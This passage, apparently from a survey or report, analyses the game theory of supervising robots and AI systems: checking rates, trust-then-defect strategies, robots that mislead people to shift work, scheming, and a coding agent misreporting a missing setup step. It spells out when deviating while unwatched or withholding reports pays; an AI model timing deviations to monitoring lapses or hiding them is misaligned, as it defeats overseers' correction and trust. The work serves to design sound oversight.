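If the trusting player checks a quarter of rounds, any gain above 12.5 is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Checking every round raises this threshold only to 47, the value of the whole remaining relationship, because a check in this game reveals what the partner has already done. By then the trusting player has suffered the loss, so the only deterrent is the prospect of losing future cooperation.

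A supervisor who watches the robot can sometimes do better by stopping the act before it succeeds. Then the robot gets $G$ only if nobody is watching, and it benefits from the act if $(1-p)(G+46)>47$.

| Chance of a check | Largest gain deterred if the check comes afterwards | Largest gain deterred if the check stops the act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 24 | 48 |
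| 90% | 42.4 | 424 |
| 100% | 47 | no limit |

At low checking rates, the two kinds of check are almost equally weak, because the robot will probably not be caught in either case. At high rates, only a check that can stop the act deters very large gains. The largest gain that checking can deter also shrinks as the robot has less future work to lose. With ten rounds left, an after-the-fact check in every round deters gains only up to 10. None of these figures depends on how much harm the act does. An act that gains the robot 5 units might lose the supervisor thousands, so a checking rate that makes deviation unprofitable for the robot may still be too low for the supervisor.

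One response is to start with small stakes and raise them as the partner proves reliable. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) showed that this is the best arrangement in a model of advice where the conflict of interest may be large. An adviser repeatedly reports a fact, which is either 0 or 1, to a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. If the decision-maker acts on its bias, the adviser finds out and stops giving it useful information. A biased decision-maker therefore holds back only when later decisions matter enough compared with the present one. If its bias is 1, as large as the difference between the two possible facts, the payoffs imply that each decision must be four times as important as the one before.

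Starting small exposes some biased partners while the stakes are still low, but it moves most of the risk to the end. If the stakes quadruple with each of five decisions, the last decision carries three quarters of the total, and a biased partner no longer needs to preserve trust for later ones. The roles differ from those of a supervisor and a robot, because in the model of Atakan and colleagues the person receiving the information is the one who may be biased. But the incentive is similar, which suggests that a supervisor shouldn't stop watching a robot just because it has been promoted to its most important task.

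### Which strategies spread

Whether exploiting trust is worthwhile also depends on how many partners are trusting. Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Each player uses one of five strategies: the trusting strategy, trust-then-defect, tit-for-tat, constant cooperation or constant defection. The trusting strategy was the most common when each check reduced a player's payoff by a small or moderate amount, up to about 0.3. It did better than tit-for-tat because it checked less often.

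The trust-then-defect strategy did best when interactions were short and the stakes were high. When interactions averaged 20 rounds and every payoff was multiplied by 1,000, it was by far the most common strategy, and the trusting strategy almost disappeared. Han and colleagues explain that the defector gains a great deal in the first round after trust is established, and the trusting players don't have enough rounds left to make up for it. In longer interactions, the trusting strategy remained the most common even at high stakes.

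The trusting strategy did best with an intermediate checking rate, because frequent checks wasted effort and rare ones gave defectors more rounds before anyone noticed. When checks took little effort and trusting players seldom made them, the option to trust reduced cooperation, because tit-for-tat players would have caught the defectors. So a supervisor who can easily check a robot gains little by checking less and may lose a lot.

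Both strategies use the same threshold in this model, so the defector knows exactly when its partner has begun to trust it. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for the trusting player, and suggest that people shouldn't readily reveal information that others could use to infer their threshold. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner puts the supervisor in this worst-case position, because it takes the trust level from the supervisor's answers. A robot that uses this information to adapt to its supervisor could also use it to work out when it could start deviating.

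Perret and colleagues extended this analysis in 2025 to two other types of game. In a "snowdrift" game, a player still gains by defecting against a cooperator, but does better by cooperating alone than if both defect. In a "stag hunt", nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the danger is being the only one who cooperates. The trusting strategy was common in all three games, despite defectors designed to exploit it. But it increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt, players who always cooperated did well without any checks, so trust added little.

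The extension also let players make mistakes. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection provokes retaliation, which provokes more. A trusting player misses many of the mistakes and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped cooperation most when players made the wrong move 2 to 3 per cent of the time, and when players made mistakes, it helped even in the stag hunt. A supervisor who overlooks a robot's occasional slip may likewise keep a useful arrangement going, but a supervisor who isn't watching will also miss the robot's first deliberate deviation.

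When Perret and colleagues lowered the checking rate from 25 to 4 per cent, cooperation rose in the snowdrift and stag hunt games and fell in the prisoner's dilemma. A designer should therefore ask which game the robot and its supervisor are playing. The designer also partly controls what tempts a robot to deviate, which is not the case with a human partner. If the planner's cost function gives the robot nothing to gain from deviations the supervisor would object to, the supervisor can check less often.

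Perret and colleagues kept the threshold and the checking rate fixed and didn't let players regain lost trust. They note that letting players regain it could help cooperation but could also help exploiters, as the example of the reforming defector shows. They also compare the trust-then-defect strategy to the risk AI safety researchers call scheming, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims during training but pursues other aims when they monitor it less. Their model shows when such a strategy would succeed, but not how often AI systems adopt it.

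### Misleading people without ill intent

A planner can arrive at this kind of behaviour by optimising an ordinary objective. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies people who don't know a robot's objective and infer it from what the robot does. The paper calls a person trusting if they assume that the robot acts only to achieve its objective, and never to influence what they believe.

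In the paper's main example, a person and a robot set a table in two turns. In each turn, one of them can fetch up to two plates. Both receive a reward of 1 for every plate on the table. Carrying $u$ plates in one turn reduces the robot's reward by $0.2\,u^2$ and the person's by $0.25\,u^2$. If the person knows the robot's penalty for carrying, the robot fetches two plates each turn and the person fetches none. With four plates on the table, the robot's total reward is $4-0.2\,(4+4)=2.4$ and the person's is 4.

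Now suppose the person doesn't know the robot's cost factor and thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1.5. The robot fetches only one plate in the first turn. A robot acting straightforwardly would do this only if its cost factor were between 1/3 and 1, so the trusting person takes the average, 2/3, which is more than three times the true value. The person now believes that the robot finds carrying hard, and fetches two plates in the second turn while the robot does nothing. The table has three plates instead of four. The robot's reward rises to $3-0.2=2.8$, and the person's falls to $3-1=2$.

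Suspicion alone doesn't always protect the person. With the same vague prior belief, a fully rational person who knows the robot might be trying to influence them still fetches two plates. But if the person starts out fairly confident that the robot's costs are low, the trick works only if they trust the robot. A suspicious person sees one plate as too little evidence, so the robot can't gain by pretending and fetches all four. In this case, trusting the robot reduces the person's reward from 4 to 2. A good idea of what the robot can do therefore protects the person better than general wariness.

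The same method can also benefit both sides. In a simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table to a target, the robot first pulled the table the wrong way. The person concluded that the robot gave a lot of weight to saving effort and took over most of the work. Both did better than they had with robots that always pushed towards the target, possibly because the simulated people had greatly underestimated this weight and the pull corrected their belief, at least at first. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, however, the wrong-way pull wasted effort and could leave the robot worse off.

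Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart. One version of the robot helped all the time. The other sometimes unbalanced the pole at the start of a trial, because its objective also rewarded it for getting the person involved. People did more of the balancing with the second robot, although the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also came away with a false belief. Asked whether the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, they gave the helpful robot an average of 5.60 out of 7 and the unbalancing one 3.45, though both had that goal. Yet they were about equally sure that they understood what the two robots wanted. (The small difference between those ratings wasn't statistically significant, and with ten people the test could have missed a moderate one.)

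Losey and Sadigh had a benign use in mind, rehabilitation after injury, where too much help from a robot can keep patients from doing the exercise they need. The robot's designers wanted people to do more, and misleading them turned out to be effective.

Guo and colleagues' reconnaissance robot deliberately gave bad advice only because its designers assumed that people who distrust it do the opposite of what it recommends. If people instead ignore a robot they distrust and use their own judgement, the bad advice has no benefit. In simulations of this case with low initial trust and accurate sensors, the team scored −809 on average, compared with −711 when the robot was designed for the correct reaction.

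The proposed correction, an extra reward for gaining trust, recovered about half of that loss and brought the score to −763. It protects against being wrong about people, but lowers the score when they really do the opposite. The reward is designed to shrink so that the robot concentrates on the mission once it has built up trust. At the first of the 15 sites, it is worth about 30 points, which is large compared with the 44 to 49 points that the right choice of gear can save. By the last site it is worth 0.04, and the robot will again give bad advice to a person who distrusts it. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to be reliable early on and almost none at the end, like the partner in the game who knows which round is the last.

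An incentive to gain trust is also different from an incentive to be honest. In these simulations the two coincide, because the robot gains trust only when its advice turns out to be right. A robot that can gain trust in other ways, for example by finishing tasks that nobody watched, could be rewarded for trust it doesn't deserve.

### Using trust and exploiting it

All of these robots plan with a model of the person's trust, and so does a robot that works faster for a supervisor who interrupts less. No single mathematical feature separates the acceptable cases from the others. A designer can better distinguish them by asking whose interests the planner includes, whether the person would agree to the policy, and whether anyone tells that person about the deviations.

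The coffee robot's best policy lowers the average cost per delivery from 12 to 9.8, but different people may bear different parts of that cost. About 6.6 of the 9.8 is the robot's effort, and 3.2 is the penalty for coffee that never arrives. A supervisor who owns the robot and pays for its upkeep may accept this exchange. If a hire company pays for the upkeep, the company saves 5.4 units per delivery while the supervisor loses 3.2 in missing coffee. The planner's result is an improvement in both cases because it adds the two costs together. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a robot hired out by a third party, or shared among several supervisors, can't have one person's reward as its only objective. Its designer should work out the costs separately for each person and see who would be better off without the deviation.

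Besides counting the right person's costs, it matters whether that person would agree to the robot's policy. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot helped the team's score when it dropped bottles on purpose to protect the wine glass, but it misled the person. A rehabilitation patient could sensibly agree to a robot that sometimes withholds its help, without wanting to know each time, but the person fetching plates would be unlikely to agree to a policy that halves their reward.

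Designers who only imagine whether a person would agree are likely to judge in their own favour, so they should ask the person where they can, and describe the real policy when they do. A supervisor might accept the robot using the short route once tests have shown it to be safe, but object to it using that route whenever the supervisor is probably looking elsewhere. The supervisor's agreement also doesn't cover visitors in the corridor, who may bear some of the risk without sharing in the saving.

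Disclosure is the clearest test of whether a policy exploits trust, because some policies stop working when the person learns about them. A supervisor who knew that a robot would comply for three tasks and then defect would keep checking it. The plate-fetching robot would gain nothing if it first announced how little effort carrying takes. Someone who knew that the robot dropped the bottles deliberately would learn nothing from the drops about how it would handle the wine glass. The rehabilitation robot passes the test because a patient who knows its general policy still has to do the exercise.

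The coffee robot passes more easily than one might expect. Its planner counts on every unwatched delivery to raise trust. Suppose instead that the robot reports every short trip afterwards, and that the supervisor reacts by lowering their trust one level, just as if they had seen it. The robot would then alternate between the short route at level 4 and the expected route at level 3. Starting from level 4, the discounted cost of all deliveries would be

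$$V_4=9.262+0.9\,(12+0.9\,V_4)\approx105.6$$

That compares with 97.4 if the robot reports nothing and 120 if it always takes the expected route. It would keep almost two thirds of its saving while telling the supervisor everything. Even if each report reduced the supervisor's trust to the lowest level, the cost would be about 112, still less than 120. A supervisor who read the reports might forbid the short route, which would eliminate the saving. A robot designed to withhold its reports for that reason would be exploiting the supervisor's trust.

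## Setting checks that do not fade as trust grows

A supervisor who wants to prevent unreported deviations can't leave the checking rate to habit, since people tend to check less as trust grows. The supervisor needs a rate that makes deviating a bad choice for the robot, however well its earlier deliveries went. Sengupta and colleagues showed how to find such a rate by treating supervision as a game between two players with different costs.

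### The monitoring game

The game is about the robot with coffee and a parcel to deliver. Two separate trips are the safe plan, which every supervisor accepts. A single tray is the risky plan, which only a fraction $r$ of supervisors would accept. The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. For a strict supervisor, who objects to the single tray, the costs are:

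| Supervisor's choice | Robot's cost: risky plan | Robot's cost: safe plan | Supervisor's cost: risky plan | Supervisor's cost: safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the plan | 23.54 | 17.80 | 1.835 | 0.95 |
| Watch the execution | 26.54 | 17.80 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Neither | 13.54 | 17.80 | 20 | 0 |

The robot is penalized 20 if the supervisor stops it, plus 3 for wasted steps if it has already set off. The supervisor's 20 in the bottom row is the penalty for being responsible for a violation they didn't notice.

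No pair of fixed choices is stable here, meaning the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If the supervisor never inspects, the robot does best with the risky plan. The supervisor would then rather inspect, which lowers their cost from 20 to 1.835. Once the supervisor inspects every plan, the robot switches to the safe one. The supervisor can then save 0.95 by not inspecting, and the cycle repeats. If the supervisor doesn't mind the single tray, the game does have such an equilibrium, in which the supervisor never inspects and the robot always takes the risky plan.

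The strict supervisor's game does have an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. The supervisor inspects about 43 per cent of plans and the robot takes the risky plan about 5 per cent of the time. Sengupta and colleagues rejected this kind of solution because a robot that sometimes takes the risky plan can't guarantee safety. They looked instead for every mix of checks that makes the safe plan cheaper for the robot. If the supervisor watches the execution with probability $q_E$ and doesn't look at all with probability $q_N$, the robot keeps to the safe plan when

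$$23.54\,(1-q_E-q_N)+26.54\,q_E+13.54\,q_N>17.80$$

which simplifies to $10\,q_N-3\,q_E<5.74$. The line where the two sides are equal is the "trust boundary".

A supervisor who only inspects plans must inspect at least 42.6 per cent of them, and one who only watches executions must watch at least 32.8 per cent. Watching deters the robot slightly more per check but takes far more of the supervisor's time. The average cost per task is 0.40 for inspecting and 2.62 for watching, so inspecting is the better choice if the robot carries out the plan it shows, as Sengupta and colleagues assume.

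They calculated this boundary only for a strict supervisor, although in their example half of all supervisors would accept the single tray. A robot that doesn't know which kind it is working for would expect only half of all checks to end with a refusal. The minimum rates then double, to 85 per cent for inspecting and 66 per cent for watching.

### How much checking is enough

A simpler case shows what the required rate depends on. Suppose the safe plan takes 29 steps and the risky one 22, and that being stopped brings the robot's total cost to 50. If the chance of being stopped is $s$, the robot has no reason to take the risky plan when

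$$22\,(1-s)+50\,s\ge 29,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s\ge\frac{7}{28}=25\%$$

A check stops the robot only if the supervisor notices the deviation and objects. If the supervisor checks a fraction $c$ of tasks and notices a deviation with probability $d$, then $s=c\,d\,(1-r)$, and the required checking rate is $0.25/(d\,(1-r))$.

| Share of supervisors who would let the risky plan pass | Checking rate needed if checks miss nothing | Checking rate needed if checks miss one deviation in five |
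|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% |
| A quarter | 33% | 42% |
| Half | 50% | 63% |
| Three quarters | 100% | no rate is enough |

If more than three quarters of supervisors would let the risky plan pass, even constant checking by a strict supervisor won't deter a robot that doesn't know whom it is working for. The supervisor can fix this by telling the robot that the single tray is unacceptable. This brings the required rate of checking back to 25 per cent, so a clear instruction can replace a lot of checking.

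In its Mars rover example, *Trust-Aware Planning* assumes that a supervisor at the highest trust level watches 24 per cent of tasks, just below the 25 per cent needed to keep the robot from deviating when every supervisor is strict. Zahedi's dissertation estimates 28 per cent from people's choices, just above that threshold. Both figures are too close to the threshold to settle whether the robot would deviate, but if half of supervisors are lenient, both are far too low to prevent it.

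The gap is wider for the robot that repeatedly delivers coffee. If the supervisor checks at the same rate at every trust level, the robot gains nothing from being trusted, so the 43 per cent threshold for a single delivery applies. When the checking rate falls with trust and the robot follows its best policy, the supervisor watches about 29 per cent of deliveries. Switching to the constant rate would therefore take 14 more checks per hundred deliveries and would prevent all 62 unwatched short trips and all 19 missed coffees.

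They would also eliminate the saving from the short route. A rate above the boundary keeps the robot on the plan that every supervisor accepts, even if the other plan is good. Supervisors who only want to know whether the short route is safe would do better to test it than to deter the robot from using it.

### How people split their time

Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring a robot and grading exam papers for pay. The students knew the payoffs and knew that the robot might take a riskier plan if they watched it too little. They had five attempts, with feedback after each. The best choice was to monitor for 19.6 minutes, or 32.7 per cent of the hour, which is the trust boundary for watching.

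On the first attempt, only five students came close to the best choice. Eighteen watched for longer than necessary and gave up money they could have earned by grading. The other nine watched too little, and the robot took the risky plan. The students stopped making extreme choices as they went on, but their final choices still differed significantly from the best one. According to Zahedi's later analysis, about 45 per cent had not come within five percentage points of the best choice after four attempts. Fifteen students earned a high average but kept changing their strategy, and sometimes watched so little that the robot took the risky plan.

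Of the 31 people who answered, 24 said they would use software that recommended the best strategy. One would trust it only if the developer had a strong background in mathematics.

Zahedi tested such a recommendation on 26 other students. They watched a robot step by step for seven rounds and could leave at any point to label images for points. Half were told that they needed to watch at least 10 of the safe plan's 29 steps. By the last round, their choices were statistically equivalent to 10 steps, within a margin of 2.5. The choices of the students without advice still differed significantly from the best one. (Zahedi gives the same t value for p-values of 0.004 and 0.279, so the reported t values are probably significance thresholds and not results.)

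This experiment shows that people follow a recommended minimum when it earns them more points. It can't show that the minimum is right, because the researchers programmed the robot to behave safely when people watched for long enough. With a real robot, someone has to estimate its costs, and an error in the estimated penalty changes the minimum. If being stopped brought the total cost in the simpler case to 40 instead of 50, the required rate would rise from 25 to 39 per cent.

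### Why checking fades when it works

A supervisor who checks often enough will find that the robot always takes the safe plan, and each check will then look like a waste of time. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analysed this problem for two AI models. One, the solver, answers questions and gains $\Omega$ from a persuasive but wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to check. An audited solver receives $r_A$ for a good answer and $r_M$ for a bad one. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a bad answer, and loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. In the usual case, the only equilibrium is

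$$p_{\text{audit}}=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M},\qquad p_{\text{good}}=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}$$

Suppose that $\Omega=2$, that $r_A$ and $r_M$ differ by 10, and that the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 per check and loses nothing from false alarms. The auditor then checks 20 per cent of answers, and 90 per cent of answers are good. If the designer makes the penalty harsher by doubling the difference between $r_A$ and $r_M$, the auditor checks only 10 per cent of answers, and the share of good answers stays at 90 per cent. Halving the auditor's loss per check, by contrast, raises that share to 95 per cent.

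Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning systems may not settle at this equilibrium, so they keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. In experiments with a small language model, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52 per cent.

A simpler remedy is for the human supervisor to commit to an inspection rate in advance and keep to it. In the monitoring game, a supervisor who inspects just over 42.6 per cent of plans whatever happens has an average cost of 0.40 per task. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, the inspection rate is almost the same, but the average cost is 0.99 because the robot sometimes takes the risky plan. Keeping to the rate therefore cuts the supervisor's average cost by more than half, even though any single inspection could be skipped without visible harm.

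People find it hard to keep checking for errors when they never find any. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several arrangements that work even when the overseer's judgement has weakened. One is to plant known errors in the system's output and see whether the overseer catches them. In the example above, a check is worth the auditor's time if at least one answer in ten is bad, so planting errors in a tenth of the answers would keep checking worthwhile even with a perfect solver. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also recommend that the overseer not benefit from approving the output.

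### When many users rely on each other's checks

A company may sell the same robot, or the same AI system, to thousands of people. Any of them can then benefit from checks that others make. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modelled this situation with one population of users and one of developers. As in the work of Perret and colleagues, trust means reduced monitoring. Developers choose to make a safe product, which has an additional cost $c$, or an unsafe one, for which they incur a penalty $v$ when someone uses it. Users have five strategies:

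- always use the product, without checking
- never use it
- use it and check every round, and stop using it after seeing that it is unsafe (tit-for-tat)
- play tit-for-tat until the product has been safe for three rounds in a row, then use it and check only a quarter of rounds
- play tit-for-tat until the product has been unsafe for three rounds in a row, then refuse it and check only a quarter of rounds

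In the main example, an interaction lasts ten rounds. A safe product is worth 4 per round to the user, an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and each use is worth 4 to the developer. Safety costs the developer 0.5 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 from users who check, because they leave after the first round. Safe development is more profitable if at least about one user in nine checks and the rest use the product without checking.

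When the developer is safe, users who check do slightly worse than those who don't. If checking lowers a user's payoff by 0.5 per round, a user who never checks gets 4, one who comes to trust the product gets 3.76 and one who always checks gets 3.5. Users who copy whoever does best will gradually stop checking, until an unsafe product becomes more profitable than a safe one.

Bashir and colleagues identified three simple outcomes that can last:

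| Long-run outcome | Condition for stability |
|---|---|
| Developers make unsafe products and nobody uses them | An unsafe product harms its users |
| Developers make unsafe products and everybody uses them | Even an unsafe product benefits its users, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Developers make safe products and everybody uses them | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

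According to the paper's summary, the safe outcome also requires the cost of occasional checks to be low enough for users. This cost isn't in the stability condition, because nobody checks once the safe outcome is established. It does affect whether the population reaches that outcome, since the first outcome can be stable under the same penalties, and it matters when penalties are weak. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, developers still became safe when the checking cost was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe products. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of this, and users then gave up the product.

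Simulated users who learned from their own experience, instead of copying others, were less sensitive to the cost of checking. When they tried a random strategy 1 per cent of the time, safe development collapsed at a checking cost of 2. When they did so 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of developers still made safe products at that cost. Random trials keep some users checking even when checking seems not worthwhile, which has the same effect as a fixed minimum rate of checks.

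The model has two gaps that matter for a supervised robot. Developers in the model are either safe or unsafe throughout, so none can behave well until users trust them and then become unsafe, as happens in the trust-then-defect game. The results therefore don't establish that checking a quarter of rounds is enough against such a developer. Regulators in the model also penalize every unsafe product in use. If they caught only one in five, each penalty would have to be more than five times the cost of safety.

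### Which tasks to check

If supervisors check less often as their trust grows, too much trust becomes harder to correct because they see fewer of the robot's mistakes. If a robot makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of tasks, a supervisor who watches 67 per cent of tasks, Zahedi's estimate for the lowest trust level, will first see one after about 150 tasks on average. A supervisor who watches 28 per cent, the estimate for the highest level, will first see one after about 355.

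A fixed rate avoids this, but only if the robot can't predict which tasks the supervisor will check. A supervisor who checks every fourth delivery deters nothing on the other three. If software picks a quarter of the deliveries at random, each one carries a 25 per cent risk of being checked. The supervisor can then tell the robot's designers the rate without harm, whereas Han and colleagues advise people to keep secret the threshold at which they begin to trust.

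Random checks treat a coffee delivery and a drug delivery alike, however, and a rate that deters the robot may still let too much harm through. If a task goes wrong with probability $q$ and does harm $H$, a check that would prevent a fraction $d$ of such cases is worth its cost $k$ when

$$q\,d\,H>k$$

With $q=1\%$, $d=0.8$ and $k=1$, the harm has to exceed 125. A missing coffee, valued at 17, doesn't justify a check for this purpose, but a scalded visitor, valued at 1,000, does. The risk of scalding would still justify the check if the supervisor came to believe that failures were five times rarer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends placing approval gates, where a system must stop and wait for permission, according to the ratio of possible harm to the cost of review.

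The stakes of a task are harder to judge when a robot may depart from expectations, because the departure can change them. Delivering coffee is a low-stakes task, but the stakes rise if the robot takes a short cut through a laboratory. Attaching the check to the action, such as opening the laboratory door, is therefore safer than attaching it to the task.

Signs of trouble are another reason to check more. *Cadence* (2026) tested this with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. A second model inspected the agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it guidance. On 155 problems the agent had failed to solve alone, frequent inspection raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. On 145 problems it had solved alone, sparse inspection kept the success rate at 88 per cent or more and reduced the additional computation by about a third. The study sorted the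 problems by results that were already known, but a supervisor has to recognise trouble as it happens. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes one such sign. A coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one, and later reported that a setup step was missing when it was there. A supervisor who noticed the first mistake would have had reason to check the later report.

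A robot could also tell the supervisor when to look. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied an agent that either acts or asks, while a person either trusts or oversees it. The person can change an action only if the agent asks while the person is overseeing. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the person learned to oversee there. The agent reached its goal without entering the lava, even though the person could only pick random moves that avoided it.

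Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, greater autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person. The main condition is that a single quantity measures whatever either side gains by changing its own behaviour, and designers have to set the rewards to make this true. The coffee robot doesn't meet this condition, because it gains from short trips that the supervisor would have stopped. A robot like that has no reason to ask first, so its supervisor needs checks that don't depend on its cooperation.

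These rules work best together. For the coffee robot, a designer could put a gate at the laboratory door, have software randomly pick deliveries to check at a rate above the boundary, and add checks after anything odd. Good test results could justify moving the short route to the list of approved plans. A run of uneventful deliveries would not lower the rate of random checks.

### Before, during or after the act

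Inspecting a plan in advance can prevent harm, but it may not deter the robot from proposing a risky one. The monitoring game assumes that a refused robot fails its task and incurs the full penalty of 20. In practice, it could carry out the safe plan instead. Its total cost after a refusal would then be 21.34 instead of 23.54, and the required inspection rate would rise from 43 to 55 per cent. If making a plan took no effort, the robot would lose nothing by being refused, and it could propose the risky plan every time in case it went uninspected. The supervisor would have to inspect every plan or add a penalty for proposing an unacceptable one.

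Inspecting a plan in advance also fails if the robot doesn't follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A supervisor can guard against this by watching the robot carry out some of its plans, or by having software compare its movements with the approved plan and stop the robot when they differ.

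Checks during the task have to come while a person can still change the outcome, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises. If the agent carries on while it waits for an answer, a refusal may come too late to prevent harm, but stopping everything lets one doubtful case hold up unrelated work. The coffee robot could wait at the laboratory door while other robots continue their deliveries.

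Checks made after the robot acts take less of the supervisor's attention, and software can apply them to every task if the robot keeps a reliable record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's own summary with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest that a person review related low-risk actions in one batch, because a stream of separate requests leads people to approve without reading.

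Later checks are more likely to find a lasting fault than a fault that is soon over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is $0.8\times8/20=0.32$ in one audit and $1-0.68^3\approx0.69$ over three, provided the fault persists from year to year. A robot's trip through the laboratory is over in a minute, so no later audit will find it unless it was logged.

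Even a perfect log deters the coffee robot only if its planner assigns a cost to being found out, and losing one level of trust is not a large enough cost. For later checks to deter the robot, the designer has to add a penalty for discovered deviations to its cost function, or the supervisor has to withdraw its permission to work alone until someone has learned why it deviated.

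## Keeping the person's picture of the robot up to date

A supervisor who no longer watches a robot usually sees only the result of its work. During the first deliveries, the supervisor correctly believes that the robot follows the route on their map. That belief becomes false when the robot switches to the 6-unit route, but the coffee still arrives, so the supervisor has no reason to change their mind.

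### What ten successes teach a supervisor

In the framework of Zahedi and colleagues, a person weighs several possible models of the robot. This framework can show how little a supervisor learns from results alone. Suppose a supervisor considers three models and thinks a permitted shortcut would make the robot slightly more reliable because the trip is shorter. The supervisor then finds that ten deliveries in a row have succeeded, but didn't watch any of them.

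| What the supervisor thinks the robot may be doing | Probability at first | Chance that a delivery succeeds | Probability after ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the supervisor's map | 80% | 0.90 | 75% |
| Using a permitted shortcut | 10% | 0.95 | 16% |
| Breaking a rule | 10% | 0.90 | 9% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of ten successes under that model. The three products are $0.8\times0.90^{10}=0.279$, $0.1\times0.95^{10}=0.060$ and $0.1\times0.90^{10}=0.035$, and dividing each by their total gives the last column. The odds between following the map and breaking a rule stay at eight to one because success is equally likely under both models. The probability of the permitted shortcut passes one half only after 41 successes in a row.

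In Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner, every unwatched success raises trust by one level, so trust reaches its highest level after at most three deliveries. The supervisor's beliefs don't justify this. Their estimate of the chance that the next coffee will arrive has risen from 0.905 to 0.908, and their estimate that it will arrive by the route on their map has fallen from 0.72 to 0.67. If the robot took the short route all ten times, their strongest belief is false.

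Watching a single delivery would teach them more. If they see the robot on a route that isn't on their map, they can rule out the first model, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of a permitted shortcut and a 37 per cent chance of a broken rule. But if they had never considered a permitted shortcut, they would now be certain that the robot was breaking a rule. Zahedi makes a similar assumption in the iterated setting, where the supervisor gives the robot's true model a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the supervisor won't consider that model without an explanation.

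### When an odd method works

In an online experiment with 123 people, Zahedi and colleagues tested how such beliefs affect trust. Participants played technology buyers deciding whether to recommend a robot. They read about its task, saw a picture and answered 15 questions about their trust. They then watched one video of the robot at work and answered similar questions. The questionnaire gives separate scores for performance (whether the robot does its job), process (whether the person can follow and predict how it does it) and purpose (why it was built).

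Each of the three scenarios had a favourable and an unfavourable video, and each person saw only one of the six. The table gives the change in total trust, in standard deviations.

| Scenario | Favourable video | Change in trust | Unfavourable video | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The robot lifts a heavy block | +1.14 | The robot tries to lift it and fails | −1.47 |
| Process | The robot puts the easiest block to reach in a bowl | +0.97 | The robot clears two blocks away to reach the one beneath | +0.65 |
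| Purpose | The robot helps the participant's friend win a contest | +0.66 | The robot helps the friend's rival | −0.15 |

In the unfavourable process video, the robot did unnecessary work, although the researchers had told participants that it should always do the task in the easiest way. Trust still rose. The performance score went up by 1.21 standard deviations, while the process score rose by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant. People gave the robot credit for succeeding but not for its method. Total trust alone would not have shown this difference, because it did not differ significantly between the group that saw the easy method and the group that saw the unnecessary work.

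The odd-method group had only 21 people, and they had seen only a picture before the video, so seeing any robot work may have raised their trust. Zahedi and colleagues had predicted that trust would fall but reported a one-sided test for a rise ($p=0.02$). A two-sided test would be fairer and gives $p \approx 0.04$.

The small change after the robot helped the rival was not significant either. This may be partly because the questionnaire's five purpose questions ask whether people have faith that the robot will complete its task, but not whose side they think it is on.

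These results cast doubt on the assumption in Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner that a deviation the supervisor sees can at best leave trust unchanged. In the planner's rover example, such a deviation always lowers trust, but in the experiment, trust rose after people saw a harmless deviation succeed. However, people in the experiment couldn't stop the robot, whereas the planner's supervisor stops it and never learns whether the route works. The experiment's deviation, clearing away two blocks, was also only inefficient, while the rover's 6-unit route looks impossible on the supervisor's map.

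A designer therefore needs to know how often a watching supervisor would let the robot finish. In the repeated coffee delivery, the short route costs 6 if the robot finishes and 20 if the supervisor stops it. If a fraction $f$ of watching supervisors let it finish, the average cost is

$$6+14\,\omega(i)\,(1-f)$$

At the lowest trust level, where $\omega=0.721$, this is below the expected route's cost of 12 once $f$ exceeds about 41 per cent. For a single delivery, the robot would then have no reason to wait until the supervisor trusted it. It could take the short route while the supervisor watched, and they would see how it works.

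### When people learn to predict the robot

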